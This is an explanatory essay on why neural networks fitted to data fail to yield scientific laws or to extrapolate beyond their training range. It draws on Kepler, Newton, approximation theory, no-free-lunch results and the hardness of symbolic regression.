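# Why deep neural networks fitted to data do not yield scientific laws, and whether this holds back AI-driven discovery

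## What a scientific law gives that a fitted network does not

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Scientists use these networks to forecast the weather, predict the shapes of proteins and stand in for slow physical simulations. A fitted network is one that has been tuned to measurements or simulations and then serves as the model of the phenomenon. A scientific law, such as Newton's law of gravitation, is a compact statement that relates named quantities, has a stated scope, and holds beyond the circumstances in which it was found. Many researchers hold that fitted networks, however accurate, do not yield laws, and some add that this holds back discovery with artificial intelligence (AI).

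### How a network turns data into predictions

The building block of a network is a small piece of arithmetic. A unit takes some input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Many units side by side form a layer, the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and a network with several layers is "deep". With one input x and a single layer of m units, the whole network is

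f(x) = c + a₁φ(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₘφ(wₘx + bₘ)

where φ is the fixed curve and the letters a, b, c and w stand for numbers that training will set. Nothing in this expression refers to planets or proteins. The same form serves for either, because with enough units it can approximate almost any smooth relationship over a limited range.

Training starts from arbitrary weights, so the first predictions are useless. The computer measures their error with a loss, often the average squared difference between prediction and measurement. It then uses calculus to find how fast the loss would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many times. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how the calculation carries the errors backwards through the layers, which lets the computer adjust millions or billions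 of weights at once. With a common choice of φ, the trained network is a function made of many flat pieces joined at their edges. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) illustrates how closely such a function can follow the data inside the region the training examples cover.

A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will predict new data well, because a function with millions of adjustable parameters can reproduce its examples, noise included, and still be wrong between them. Researchers therefore keep some data out of training and test the network on it. *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2024) describes this test as the usual last step before scientists start to use the results.

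A good score on held-out data shows only that a network predicts well in the range those data come from. Suppose an engineer hangs loads of one to ten kilograms on a spring, records how far it stretches, and holds out every fifth reading. A good score on those readings shows that the network can interpolate, that is, predict inside its training range. It gives no information about a load of fifty kilograms, which may permanently deform the spring. Predicting that case is extrapolation. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) make the same distinction formally in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*. Statistical learning theory, they write, mostly concerns new samples from the training domain, while extrapolation concerns samples from outside it. They add that extrapolation has no unique answer in general, since infinitely many functions agree inside the domain but differ beyond it, so choosing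 among them requires something other than the data.

### Kepler, Newton and what a law adds

Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's planetary observations, the best of their time, to find three laws, and published the first two in 1609 and the third in 1619. Planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun. Unlike a table of positions, the third law lets anyone calculate by hand how long a planet's year is from its distance relative to the Earth's. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year must last about √(5.2³), or 11.9, Earth years.

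But astronomers of the time had no strong reason to believe the rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, Isaac Newton knew by 1680 of seven ways to calculate planetary orbits, all about equally accurate. Kepler's own method could misplace a planet by as much as a quarter of the Moon's width. All seven used an ellipse, but only two used the rule of equal areas to locate the planet on it. The existing observations could not settle which method was right. Users of fitted networks face the same difficulty when several networks score alike on held-out data.

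Newton's *Principia* of 1687 changed what the choice depended on. In modern notation, the force between two bodies is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant that is the same for every pair of bodies. Newton opened the book with definitions of mass, force and other quantities, and in each one he stressed how to measure the thing. He also worked out when Kepler's ellipses would be exact: if the Sun stood still and the planets did not pull on one another. Neither condition holds, so real orbits depart from ellipses. Because Newton had stated the conditions, each departure became evidence of some further force, where before it could have been an accident of the fit.

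Newton and others then applied the same short law of gravitation to problems that had played no part in finding it. Newton calculated the paths of comets, which travel among the planets at steep angles to their orbits and sometimes in the opposite direction. For the comet of 1723, no calculated position was off by more than a sixtieth of a degree. He also showed that the Earth should be flattened and that gravity should vary with latitude. Some applications stayed incomplete for decades. He attributed the tides to the Moon and the Sun but got no further, and his calculation of one feature of the Moon's orbit was off by a factor of two until others corrected it after his death. The most famous success came in 1846. Uranus had strayed from its predicted path, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course. According to *The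 advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024), observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

Newton's law has limits too, and astronomers found one in Mercury's orbit. The point of the orbit nearest the Sun, the perihelion, moves forward by 5,599.7 arcseconds per century as seen from Earth (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Berche and Medina attribute 5,025.6 arcseconds of this to the slow wobble of the Earth's axis and about 531.5 to the pull of the other planets, which leaves some 43 without a Newtonian cause. As *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* recounts, Le Verrier reported the excess in 1859, and Simon Newcomb refined its size in 1882. Astronomers looked for another hidden planet and found none. Asaph Hall tried changing the law's exponent from 2 to 2.00000016, which gave the right result for Mercury but the wrong results for the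 other planets. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the 43 arcseconds in 1915. Physicists now treat Newton's law as a limiting case of Einstein's theory, highly accurate under restricted conditions, though part of that scope became known only after two centuries of use.

Hall's failure shows an advantage of having few symbols. The same exponent applies to every planet, so nobody could adjust it for Mercury alone. A network fitted to the positions of all the planets has more weights than it needs, and training would probably have fitted the 43 arcseconds as one more pattern in the data. The forecasts for Mercury would have been better, but no one would have noticed an anomaly that needed explaining.

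A short formula is not necessarily a law, though, as Newton's work on fluid resistance shows. He assumed that the resistance of air or water to a moving sphere was a sum of separate terms, each proportional to a different power of the sphere's velocity. He measured the resistance by dropping spheres from the dome of St Paul's Cathedral, and his data were very good. But the assumption was false, because a fluid's viscosity and inertia do not act separately, and physicists understood the mistake only at the start of the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result "merely a curve-fit".

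### Two meanings of "explainable"

Scientists often say that a law is explainable, or interpretable, and that a network is not. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) examined what researchers mean by "interpretable" in equation discovery and symbolic regression, two related fields in which a computer searches for a short formula that fits data. In all sixteen works they tabulated, interpretability meant, at least in part, that the formula is short and made of familiar functions. Only two also required an account of mechanism, meaning that someone can state what each term stands for physically.

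A short formula is not always easy to interpret. Rowan and Doostan consider a beam fixed at one end, with a force F pushing on the other, and a fit that gives the displacement as u = λ₁F − λ₂F². An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam stiffening as it deforms. The engineer also knows to distrust the formula at large forces, where it predicts that pushing harder bends the beam less. If F is instead hours of study and u a test score relative to the average, the formula is just as short, but its terms have no obvious meaning and it is unclear where the formula stops applying.

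A formula can also be hard to read and still have a clear place in a theory. Engineers describe rubber-like materials by the energy that a deformation stores in them, and Rowan and Doostan quote a fitted expression for this energy that is full of nested exponentials. Its behaviour is hard to see at a glance, but its role in mechanics is clear, and they argue that the role would be just as clear if a neural network replaced the expression. Kepler's rules, by contrast, were easy to read in 1619 but had no mechanism behind them until Newton derived them some seventy years later.

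Machine-learning researchers have also adopted the contrast between Kepler and Newton. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) contrasts Kepler's geometric fits, which predict what happens next, with Newton's laws, which explain why. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits well had also learned Newton's forces.

Rowan and Doostan propose calling a model interpretable only if a scientist can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is a measured component inside a model with such a derivation. They accept that the basic principles themselves do not qualify. By this standard the law of gravitation was not interpretable in 1687, when Newton offered no cause for the attraction; Christiaan Huygens thought the idea absurd. So the definition is useful for judging a new term in an existing theory, but requiring a mechanism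 is too strict a test of whether something is a law. A readable formula has value even before anyone derives it. Rowan and Doostan grant that someone may later derive a short formula, as Newton did with Kepler's, and King gives the similar case of Balmer's formula for the colours of light that hydrogen emits, which physicists had before quantum mechanics explained it.

"Explainable AI" is also the name of a research field, where the phrase usually has a narrower meaning. The field's methods identify which parts of the input most affected a network's output, such as the section of a heart trace that led to a diagnosis. Mengaldo argues that this information about the network can prompt discoveries, but he leaves it to human scientists to work out why those inputs matter.

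### Why a network's knowledge is "implicit"

Dakhmouche and Gorji point out that a fitted network is an explicit expression, just as a symbolic model is, and one could print it. In Newton's formula, m₁ means the mass of a body wherever it appears, and a physicist can state that meaning without doing any particular calculation. King calls the knowledge in a network implicit because its individual weights have no such meaning. A single regularity may depend on thousands of weights, each of which may also contribute to many other regularities. A scientist may therefore be unable to identify the regularity behind a network's accurate predictions.

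*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists things people can do with explicit knowledge but cannot do, or can do only poorly, with implicit knowledge: read it, correct one piece of it, combine pieces, share it, test it against new data and record where it came from. Testing and sharing seem less decisive, since anyone can test a network's predictions and copy its weights. But a network's parts are hard to use separately. Le Verrier could take the law of gravitation out of the theory of known planets and apply it to an unknown one, whereas there is no comparable way to extract a single regularity from a network's weights and use it elsewhere.

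It is unclear how firm this barrier is. King notes that networks trained only on protein sequences form internal patterns that correspond to the proteins' structure and function. He also notes that engineers can build known physics into a network, for example by making its predicted forces rotate with the molecule. A network's weights or design can therefore contain some scientific content. But scientists have to work out what the learned content means after training, and King considers that problem unsolved for networks with billions of weights.

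### Three claims in one thesis

Dakhmouche and Gorji state the general thesis in the terms of fluid dynamics. A network trained only on smooth flow gives very inaccurate predictions for turbulent flow, whereas one set of equations, the Navier–Stokes equations, covers both. From cases like this it is a short step to the view that AI will not advance science much until it produces laws. That view bundles together three claims, and they need different evidence:

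- A fitted network is not in the form of a law.
- A fitted network fails outside its training range.
- The absence of laws limits what AI can discover.

The claim about form is close to true by definition for the raw network. The open questions are whether someone can extract a law from it afterwards and how often the extracted formula is right. The claim about extrapolation is empirical, and its truth may vary by network and field. It also does not follow from the claim about form. Newton's resistance formula had the form of a law and still failed, and a network with the right physics built into its design might stay accurate in conditions absent from its training data.

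The claim about discovery concerns the practice of science more than the properties of networks, and it could be false even if the other two claims were true. King observes that AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence, contains no compact theory of how proteins fold. Biologists nonetheless have its predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. The accuracy of these predictions does not settle whether a theory of folding would have helped biologists make more progress.

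All three claims concern networks that serve as the model of a phenomenon. A large language model, a network trained on text, can instead propose a formula for others to test. King describes a system called LLM-SR, in which a language model proposes equations as short programs, a separate numerical routine fits their constants, and the system keeps or drops each proposal according to how well it fits the data. The language model's weights are unreadable, but the predictions come from the formula, and a physicist can read it, check its units and try it on new conditions without knowing how the language model arrived at it. A fitted network's failure on turbulent flow is therefore no evidence against an equation that a language model proposed, though such an equation can turn out to be a curve-fit as easily as Newton's did.

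## What theory says about networks outside their training range

Without training any networks, mathematicians can settle part of the claim that fitted networks fail outside their training range. The first theorem to consider is in the networks' favour.

### A guarantee for a bounded region

The universal approximation theorem concerns what a network can represent. Take any continuous function g on a closed and bounded region K, such as the interval from 1 to 2, and any tolerance ε greater than zero. Then some network f with a single hidden layer satisfies

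|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K

provided that the fixed curve φ is continuous and is not a polynomial. The number of units it needs depends on g and on ε. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, which is no assurance that training will find them, and it puts no limit on the error outside K.

Van Nuland (2023), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, calls it a common misconception that networks can approximate every continuous function over an unlimited range. With the usual activation functions, no network stays close to sin x or eˣ along the whole line, and the standard theorems allow errors that grow exponentially, or faster, with the size of the input. But if a function approaches zero in every direction, a network with one hidden layer can stay within any chosen tolerance of it everywhere. An inverse-square force, from r = 1 outwards, is one example. A network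 that approximates it at every distance therefore exists, and the difficulty is finding its weights from measurements over a short range.

### Why the data cannot choose the continuation

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the functions x² and 4ˣ⁻¹. Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2. Halfway between, they equal 2.25 and 2, so noisy measurements might not distinguish them. At x = 10, the first is 100 and the second is 262,144.

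They also calculate how little measurements inside the training range may help. Suppose that two candidate functions differ by a typical (root-mean-square) amount ε over that range, and that a scientist has n measurements with random errors of standard deviation σ. Whatever procedure the scientist uses, its chance of picking the right candidate, in the worse of the two cases, is at most

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

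where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the candidates differ by a hundredth of the measurement error and there are 100 measurements, the limit is 52%, hardly better than tossing a coin. Scores on held-out data from the same range fall under this limit as well. A million measurements would settle this particular choice, but there are always other candidates that lie closer together.

More broadly, the no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learning method has the same error as random guessing on unseen cases, when averaged equally over all possible truths. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. A learning method has seen six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible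 truths about those two. Whatever the method predicts, it is entirely right under one of them, entirely wrong under another and half right under the remaining two, so its average error is one half.

The average gives equal weight to every possible truth, including those in which the seen bowls have nothing to do with the unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They conclude only that any method that predicts from data alone must have an inductive bias, a preference among the functions that fit. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) puts this idea into a formula, in which a method's performance on new inputs depends on how well its preferences are aligned with the real world.

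Simplicity is one candidate for a good general preference. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a universal bias of this sort is enough for every problem with some structure to exploit. Physicists are probably doing much the same thing when they prefer a short law. But *BEACONS* (2026), a work on neural solvers for physical equations, notes that even if Occam's razor were a theorem, there would be other reasonable criteria for a correct continuation. Simplicity also does little to help choose between the pair above, since x² and 4ˣ⁻¹ are about equally short.

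### How common networks continue

How a network extrapolates beyond its data depends largely on the activation function φ. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. With one input x, the term aᵢφ(wᵢx + bᵢ) is flat on one side of the point x = −bᵢ/wᵢ and a sloping line on the other, so m units produce at most m bends. To the right of the last bend, units with negative wᵢ output zero, so the slope is constant and equals the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units with positive wᵢ.

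In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020), Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda proved the same for ReLU networks of any depth and any number of inputs: along any ray, the prediction approaches a straight line. Their theorem doesn't establish where the line begins, so the last bend could in principle lie far outside the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved that the slope approaches a constant at a rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray. This proof covers extremely wide two-layer networks under standard simplifying assumptions about training. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in every case, so the predictions became straight almost as soon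 as they left the training range. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains this intuitively: there are no data points outside the range to make training form more bends there.

Outside their training range, the networks of Xu and colleagues did well on linear functions but failed on squares, square roots and cosines. Even for linear functions, the training examples had to cover every direction. Errors outside the range were much larger if one input had the same value in all the examples.

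Networks with S-shaped activation functions, tanh or sigmoid, behave differently because each unit levels off for large inputs. Dakhmouche and Gorji proved that the whole network approaches a constant exponentially fast as inputs tend to infinity, at a rate that depends on the weights. Their short statement of the result (Proposition 2) is stronger than what they proved, since it says the convergence happens as inputs approach the border of the training domain. For a training range from −1 to 1, the single unit tanh(5x) reaches 99% of its final value at x = 0.53, inside the range. The unit tanh(0.01x) stays within about 1% of a straight line up to x = 17 and reaches 99% of its final value only at x = 265. A tanh network may therefore flatten immediately or first continue the trend for many times the width of its data, depending on its weights.

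With images or text as input, predictions again typically drift towards a constant. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested this on eight datasets. As rotation, noise or a change of style made inputs less like the training data, predictions moved towards the single answer that would be best if the network ignored its input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the networks' built-in constants determined the output. Many of the tested networks were ReLU networks, but the finding is consistent with their straight-line behaviour as inputs grow along a ray, because rotating a photograph makes it unfamiliar without making its pixel values large. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

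None of these networks can continue a cycle forever, because far from the training data their output approaches a straight line or a constant. Ziyin and colleagues trained networks with 512 units on a sine wave between −5 and 5. Outside that interval, the ReLU network's output continued along a straight line and the tanh network's levelled off. They proposed a different activation function, x + sin²x, called Snake, and proved that a wide enough Snake network can match any continuous periodic function along the whole real line. Again, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. According to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), training often pushed the Snake networks' frequency as high as it would go instead of finding the right one.

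Changing the inputs can work better than changing φ. Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network on a sine from −π to π and tested it from π to 3π. The average error was 0.3% in the training range and 155.9% outside it. When the inputs were sin x and cos x instead of x, the same kind of network had an average error of 0.3% in both ranges. Every test point then had the same pair of inputs as some point in the training range, so the task became interpolation. However, the researchers had supplied the period themselves by choosing those inputs.

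A network can also get such a preference from earlier training. TimesFM is a foundation model for time series, a large network trained on broad data and then applied to particular tasks. It continued the plain sine with an error of 8.9%. Aguilar and colleagues then gave it values from a polynomial that nearly matches the sine between −π and π but departs from it after π. TimesFM wrongly continued the series as a sine, with an error of 99.8%.

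### An inverse-square force fitted from r = 1 to r = 2

Suppose a physicist measures an attractive force that equals 1/r², in suitable units, at many distances between 1 and 2, and fits a ReLU network to the results. The network can approximate the curve with straight pieces joined end to end, and a hundred pieces of equal width are enough to keep the error below 0.0001 throughout that range.

At r = 2 the force is 0.25 and its slope, −2/r³, is −0.25. If the network carries on along the tangent from there, its prediction is

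f(r) = 0.25 − 0.25(r − 2)

A trained network need not follow the tangent exactly, but the tangent is a fair approximation. In the experiments in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025), standard ReLU networks continued the local trend at the edge of the data. Fitting a power law A/rⁿ to the same measurements gives A = 1 and n = 2.

| Distance r | True force | Tangent from r = 2 | Fitted power law |
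|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −1.75 | 0.01 |

At r = 3 the predicted attraction is zero, and at r = 4 the prediction is a repulsion four times as strong as the true attraction. More measurements between 1 and 2 would not help, because they would only bring the last straight piece closer to the tangent.

The power law succeeds because the physicist assumed the right form. If the force had fallen off exponentially, the power law would have been wrong at large distances. Aguilar and colleagues deliberately fitted the wrong form, an exponential, to noisy values of x² for x between 1 and 2. The average error was 3.2% inside that range and more than 9,999% between 2 and 10. The correct form had errors of 1.0% and 3.2% over the same ranges.

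They repeated the comparison with Kepler's third law, using NASA's archive of planets around other stars. They fitted the models to 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance and tested them on 481 farther out. Given the orbit's size and the star's mass, a network predicted the planet's period with an error of 6.9% on the inner planets and 79.0% on the outer ones. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of the same quantities had an error of 3.8% on the outer planets. Its exponents were 1.493 for the orbit's size and −0.493 for the star's mass, close to the law's 1.5 and −0.5. This agreement is less impressive because astronomers often use the law to calculate the size of such a planet's orbit from its period, but the network had the same data. With the logarithms as inputs, the network's error on the outer planets was still 60.9%, because the relation was now a straight line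 but nothing in the network favoured straight lines strongly enough.

### Dakhmouche and Gorji's explanation

Dakhmouche and Gorji attribute such failures to a lack of variety in a network's building blocks. Familiar functions obey differential equations, such as y″ = −y for a sine and y′ = y for an exponential. Dakhmouche and Gorji use the order and algebraic type of these equations to measure how far two functions differ in structure. Sine and cosine count as the same by this measure, since one is a shifted copy of the other. A network combines many copies of one kind of block, and they argue that this restricts which functions it can continue beyond its training range.

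Their Proposition 1 concerns models whose blocks lack variety. For any such model and any number M, some smooth function fits the data as closely as one likes yet differs from every version of the model by more than M somewhere. The exact condition, given in an appendix, is very strict. Every block must satisfy the same linear differential equation with constant coefficients on the interval that contains the data, whatever the weights. A model built only from sin x and cos x meets the condition because all its versions satisfy y″ + y = 0.

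Ordinary networks do not meet this condition. The solutions of these equations are combinations of exponentials, sines, cosines and polynomials, which include neither tanh(wx + b) with nonzero w nor a ReLU unit whose bend falls inside the interval. By the universal approximation theorem, wide networks can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on the interval, which rules out a gap of size M. The gap also lies on the interval that contains the data, so the proposition describes a model that fits badly between its data points rather than one that extrapolates badly.

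Proposition 2, on flattening, does apply to ordinary tanh and sigmoid networks. Its first part is that such a network obeys a polynomial differential equation with constant solutions. This alone doesn't rule out a lasting cycle, since y″ = −y has the constant solution y = 0 but also has sine solutions. The second part rules out a lasting cycle because it establishes that the network approaches a constant exponentially.

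They also tried a remedy, a network that adds subnetworks of different depths, all with sigmoid units. Compared with a standard network, it reduced the mean squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine function and from 1.592 to 0.416 on a more complex periodic function. The error fell less on a quadratic, from 0.218 to 0.149, and rose on a tanh curve, from 0.0018 to 0.0076. On electricity data, averaged over three runs, the improvement was 23% for the shortest forecast window and 1% for the longest.

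The large gain on the sine cannot last farther from the training range, because the modified network still consists of sigmoid units and so, by Proposition 2, must also level off. The standard network did best on the tanh curve, the only target that levels off as its own units do. These results fit a simpler explanation than structural variety, namely that a network extrapolates well when its built-in bias happens to match the function. Xu and colleagues had already reported this pattern when they varied φ. Tanh networks extrapolated tanh curves well if the training range was wide enough, and two-layer networks with φ(x) = x² extrapolated quadratics well. Four-layer networks with the same φ failed on quadratics because stacking squares produces polynomials of higher degree.

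### Is every prediction in high dimensions an extrapolation?

When the training range is an interval, as it has been so far, it is obvious whether a test point lies inside it. This is less obvious with thousands of input variables. A common definition uses the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Predictions inside the hull count as interpolation, and those outside it count as extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition modern networks almost always extrapolate. If so, the general claim that networks cannot extrapolate must be false.

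The argument rests on a theorem from geometry. If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about ten trillion for 100 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues reached the same conclusion with real data. They took a trained network's internal representations of a million photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and checked how many test photographs fell inside the hull. The share was 90% when they used 10 components of the representation, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Networks still classify such photographs very well.

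Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that most of the dimensions are only apparent. He took the last hidden layer of several image classifiers, 128 numbers per image, and trained a second network to compress these numbers into a much shorter list and reconstruct them from it. Eight numbers, or even four, preserved classification accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images did lie inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply. No corner of a cube lies in the hull of the other corners, but this information was lost when they reduced high-dimensional cubes to two dimensions with eight popular methods. Whether a point lies inside the hull therefore depends on the coordinates chosen.

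Bonnasse-Gahot also found, perhaps more usefully, that how close a test image was to the training images predicted the network's accuracy better than whether it was in the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) likewise reports that the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, lie outside the hull but not very far from it.

The objection therefore shows that the convex hull is a poor definition of the training range in high dimensions. It does not show that networks work under new conditions, because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs. When a force depends on one distance, the hull of the data is just the interval from 1 to 2, and r = 4 is outside the training range on any definition.

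Scientific data can also lack any variation in a condition, a case neither side considers. If every measurement was taken at the same temperature, the data contain no information about the effect of temperature, however many measurements there are. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) proposes the word "hyperpolation" for predictions outside the slice of possibilities on which all the data lie. The networks of Xu and colleagues went wrong in this situation even on linear functions.

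### When extrapolation can be proved

Most theory about changed conditions bounds the error under the new conditions by the error under the old ones plus a term for the distance between the two. More data does not shrink the second term, so the bound is of little use when the change is large. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) obtained stronger guarantees in *Into the danger zone* by assuming much more about the target function, which must be holomorphic. This roughly means that its values near any point, including points with complex coordinates, determine it completely.

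With one variable, the function's nearest singularity determines how far the guarantee extends. The inverse-square force becomes infinite at r = 0, which is 1.5 below the middle of the training range. The guarantee extends almost as far above the middle, to just short of r = 3. Within those limits, a polynomial of increasing degree converges to the true force, even though the method does not assume a power law. There is no guarantee at r = 4. Measurement errors may also grow with the polynomial's degree. At r = 2.5 and degree ten, the theoretical upper limit on this growth is a factor of about five million. A lower degree reduces error growth, but then the predictions improve much more slowly as the polynomial grows.

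Adcock and colleagues' main result concerns functions of many variables whose later variables matter less and less. For these functions, the error outside the training range can shrink as a power of the number of training examples, as the error inside it does, without the loss of stability. They call this a "blessing of high dimensionality". They also trained networks of a more ordinary kind on an engineering formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations. In both tests, the error under changed conditions fell steadily with more data, though more slowly than the error under the original conditions.

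Networks do not always fail outside their training range, but the proofs of this apply only to specially constructed networks that imitate polynomials and perform no better than polynomials would. The proofs do not cover forecasts further into the future or equations absent from the training data. They also require a smoothness that many problems in science lack.

Other guarantees make predictions safer but not necessarily correct. Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single layer normalisation, a common step that rescales the signals inside a network, keeps the average output of very wide networks within a fixed bound, however extreme the input. For the inverse-square force, this would prevent the network from predicting enormous repulsion at great distances, but the prediction could still have the wrong sign.

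To help a network get the right answer outside its training range, Xu and colleagues suggest building the nonlinear part of the problem into the network or its inputs, so that it only has to learn a linear relation. They found support for this in three tasks, including one on the motion of bodies under gravity. For example, a network given 1/r² as an input only has to learn a straight line. But the scientist must then know the form of the law or find it by some other means, and finding it from data can be hard.

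A network given an almost correct form may still extrapolate badly. Aguilar and colleagues gave a network periodic inputs with a frequency 10% too low. Compared with using the right frequency, this made its error slightly smaller inside the training range but about thirty times as large outside it. They recommend choosing between candidate forms by their errors on measurements just beyond the training range. In 300 trials with a sine, this test picked the periodic form every time. Cross-validation, the usual method, repeatedly holds out part of the training data; it picked the periodic form in 81% of trials and a polynomial in the rest. The recommended test requires some measurements outside the training range, and it can only pick from the candidate forms it is given.

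## Limits on recovering a law from data by any method

Whatever method a scientist uses to find the form of a law from data, the search through possible formulas may take too long, and the data may fit several formulas equally well. A faster computer helps with the search, but it cannot determine which of the formulas that fit is correct.

### The cost of the search

The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their length. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) gives the example of the longest formula in AI Feynman, a standard test collection for symbolic regression. Drawn as a tree of operations and variables, the formula has 40 nodes, and there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to label that tree. But a large number of candidates does not by itself make a search hard. A computer can sort a list of thirty names instantly, even though the list has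 more possible orders than the tree has labelings.

Computer scientists therefore ask whether any method can avoid going through the candidates. They call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, which is the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010), in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, considered systems with a finite number of states, such as a molecule that hops between several shapes. A list p of the probabilities of the states changes over time according to

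dp/dt = Lp

where L is a table of constant transition rates. An experimenter measures a "snapshot" E, which gives the probability of ending in each state after one unit of time, for every starting state. Since E = e^L, finding the rates means taking a logarithm of E. But E can have infinitely many logarithms, much as a photograph of a wheel does not reveal how many full turns the wheel has made. Most of these logarithms contain impossible negative rates. The task is to find whole numbers of "turns" that make all the rates possible, and Cubitt and colleagues showed how to write any instance of a known NP-hard logic puzzle in this form.

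They proved the same for quantum systems. They also showed that the problem stays hard with any number of snapshots, and when the answer need only be right to within a small measurement error. However, the proof covers every system of this kind, including contrived ones. They remark that the systems scientists actually encounter are typically much easier to analyse, but leave open why. For systems with few degrees of freedom, they provide a practical method guaranteed to give the right answer.

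*Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proves the claim in its title by turning a problem about sums into a symbolic regression problem. The sum problem is to decide whether one can reach a target exactly by adding whole numbers from a given list, using each as often as one likes. With 6, 9 and 20, for example, one can reach 44, as 20 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6, but not 43. The corresponding symbolic regression problem has a single observation, such as x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9, x₃ = 20 and an output of 43. If addition is the only operation allowed, some formula fits exactly if and only if the sum problem has a solution. The sum problem is NP-hard when the list can be of any length, so symbolic regression is too.

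Their proof uses one observation and many variables, requires zero error and does not favor short formulas. Scientists usually have many noisy observations of a few variables, and they want a short formula. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) also describes the proof as limited and gives another, based on a different NP-hard problem.

NP-hardness means that no fast method solves every instance of a problem unless P = NP, but typical instances may still be easy. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts a proof by Blum and Rivest that training a neural network can be hard even with two hidden units. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that finding weights that bring the error below a given threshold is ∃ℝ-complete, which probably makes it harder than the problems in NP. Engineers nevertheless train networks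 with billions of weights. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) suggests that the success of trained networks depends on special properties of real data and of the training methods. The same may be true of symbolic regression when the law is short and has few variables. The hardness results therefore give no reason to expect networks to do better or worse than formula searches.

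### Exact data that fit more than one law

If two laws agree on all the data, even unlimited computing power cannot show which is correct. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari, 2026) gives the example of a planet on a perfectly circular orbit, which could be held there by either an inverse-square force or a spring force proportional to distance. If the two forces are equal at the orbit's radius, no observation of this planet can tell them apart, although at twice the radius the spring force would be eight times as strong as the inverse-square force. If the planet's distance varies by 1% either way, the forces differ by up to about 3%, and halving that variation quadruples the number of measurements needed to distinguish them. Observing a second planet farther out would also distinguish them, because both planets would have the same year under the spring force, whereas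 the outer planet would have a longer year under the inverse-square force, as Kepler's third law states.

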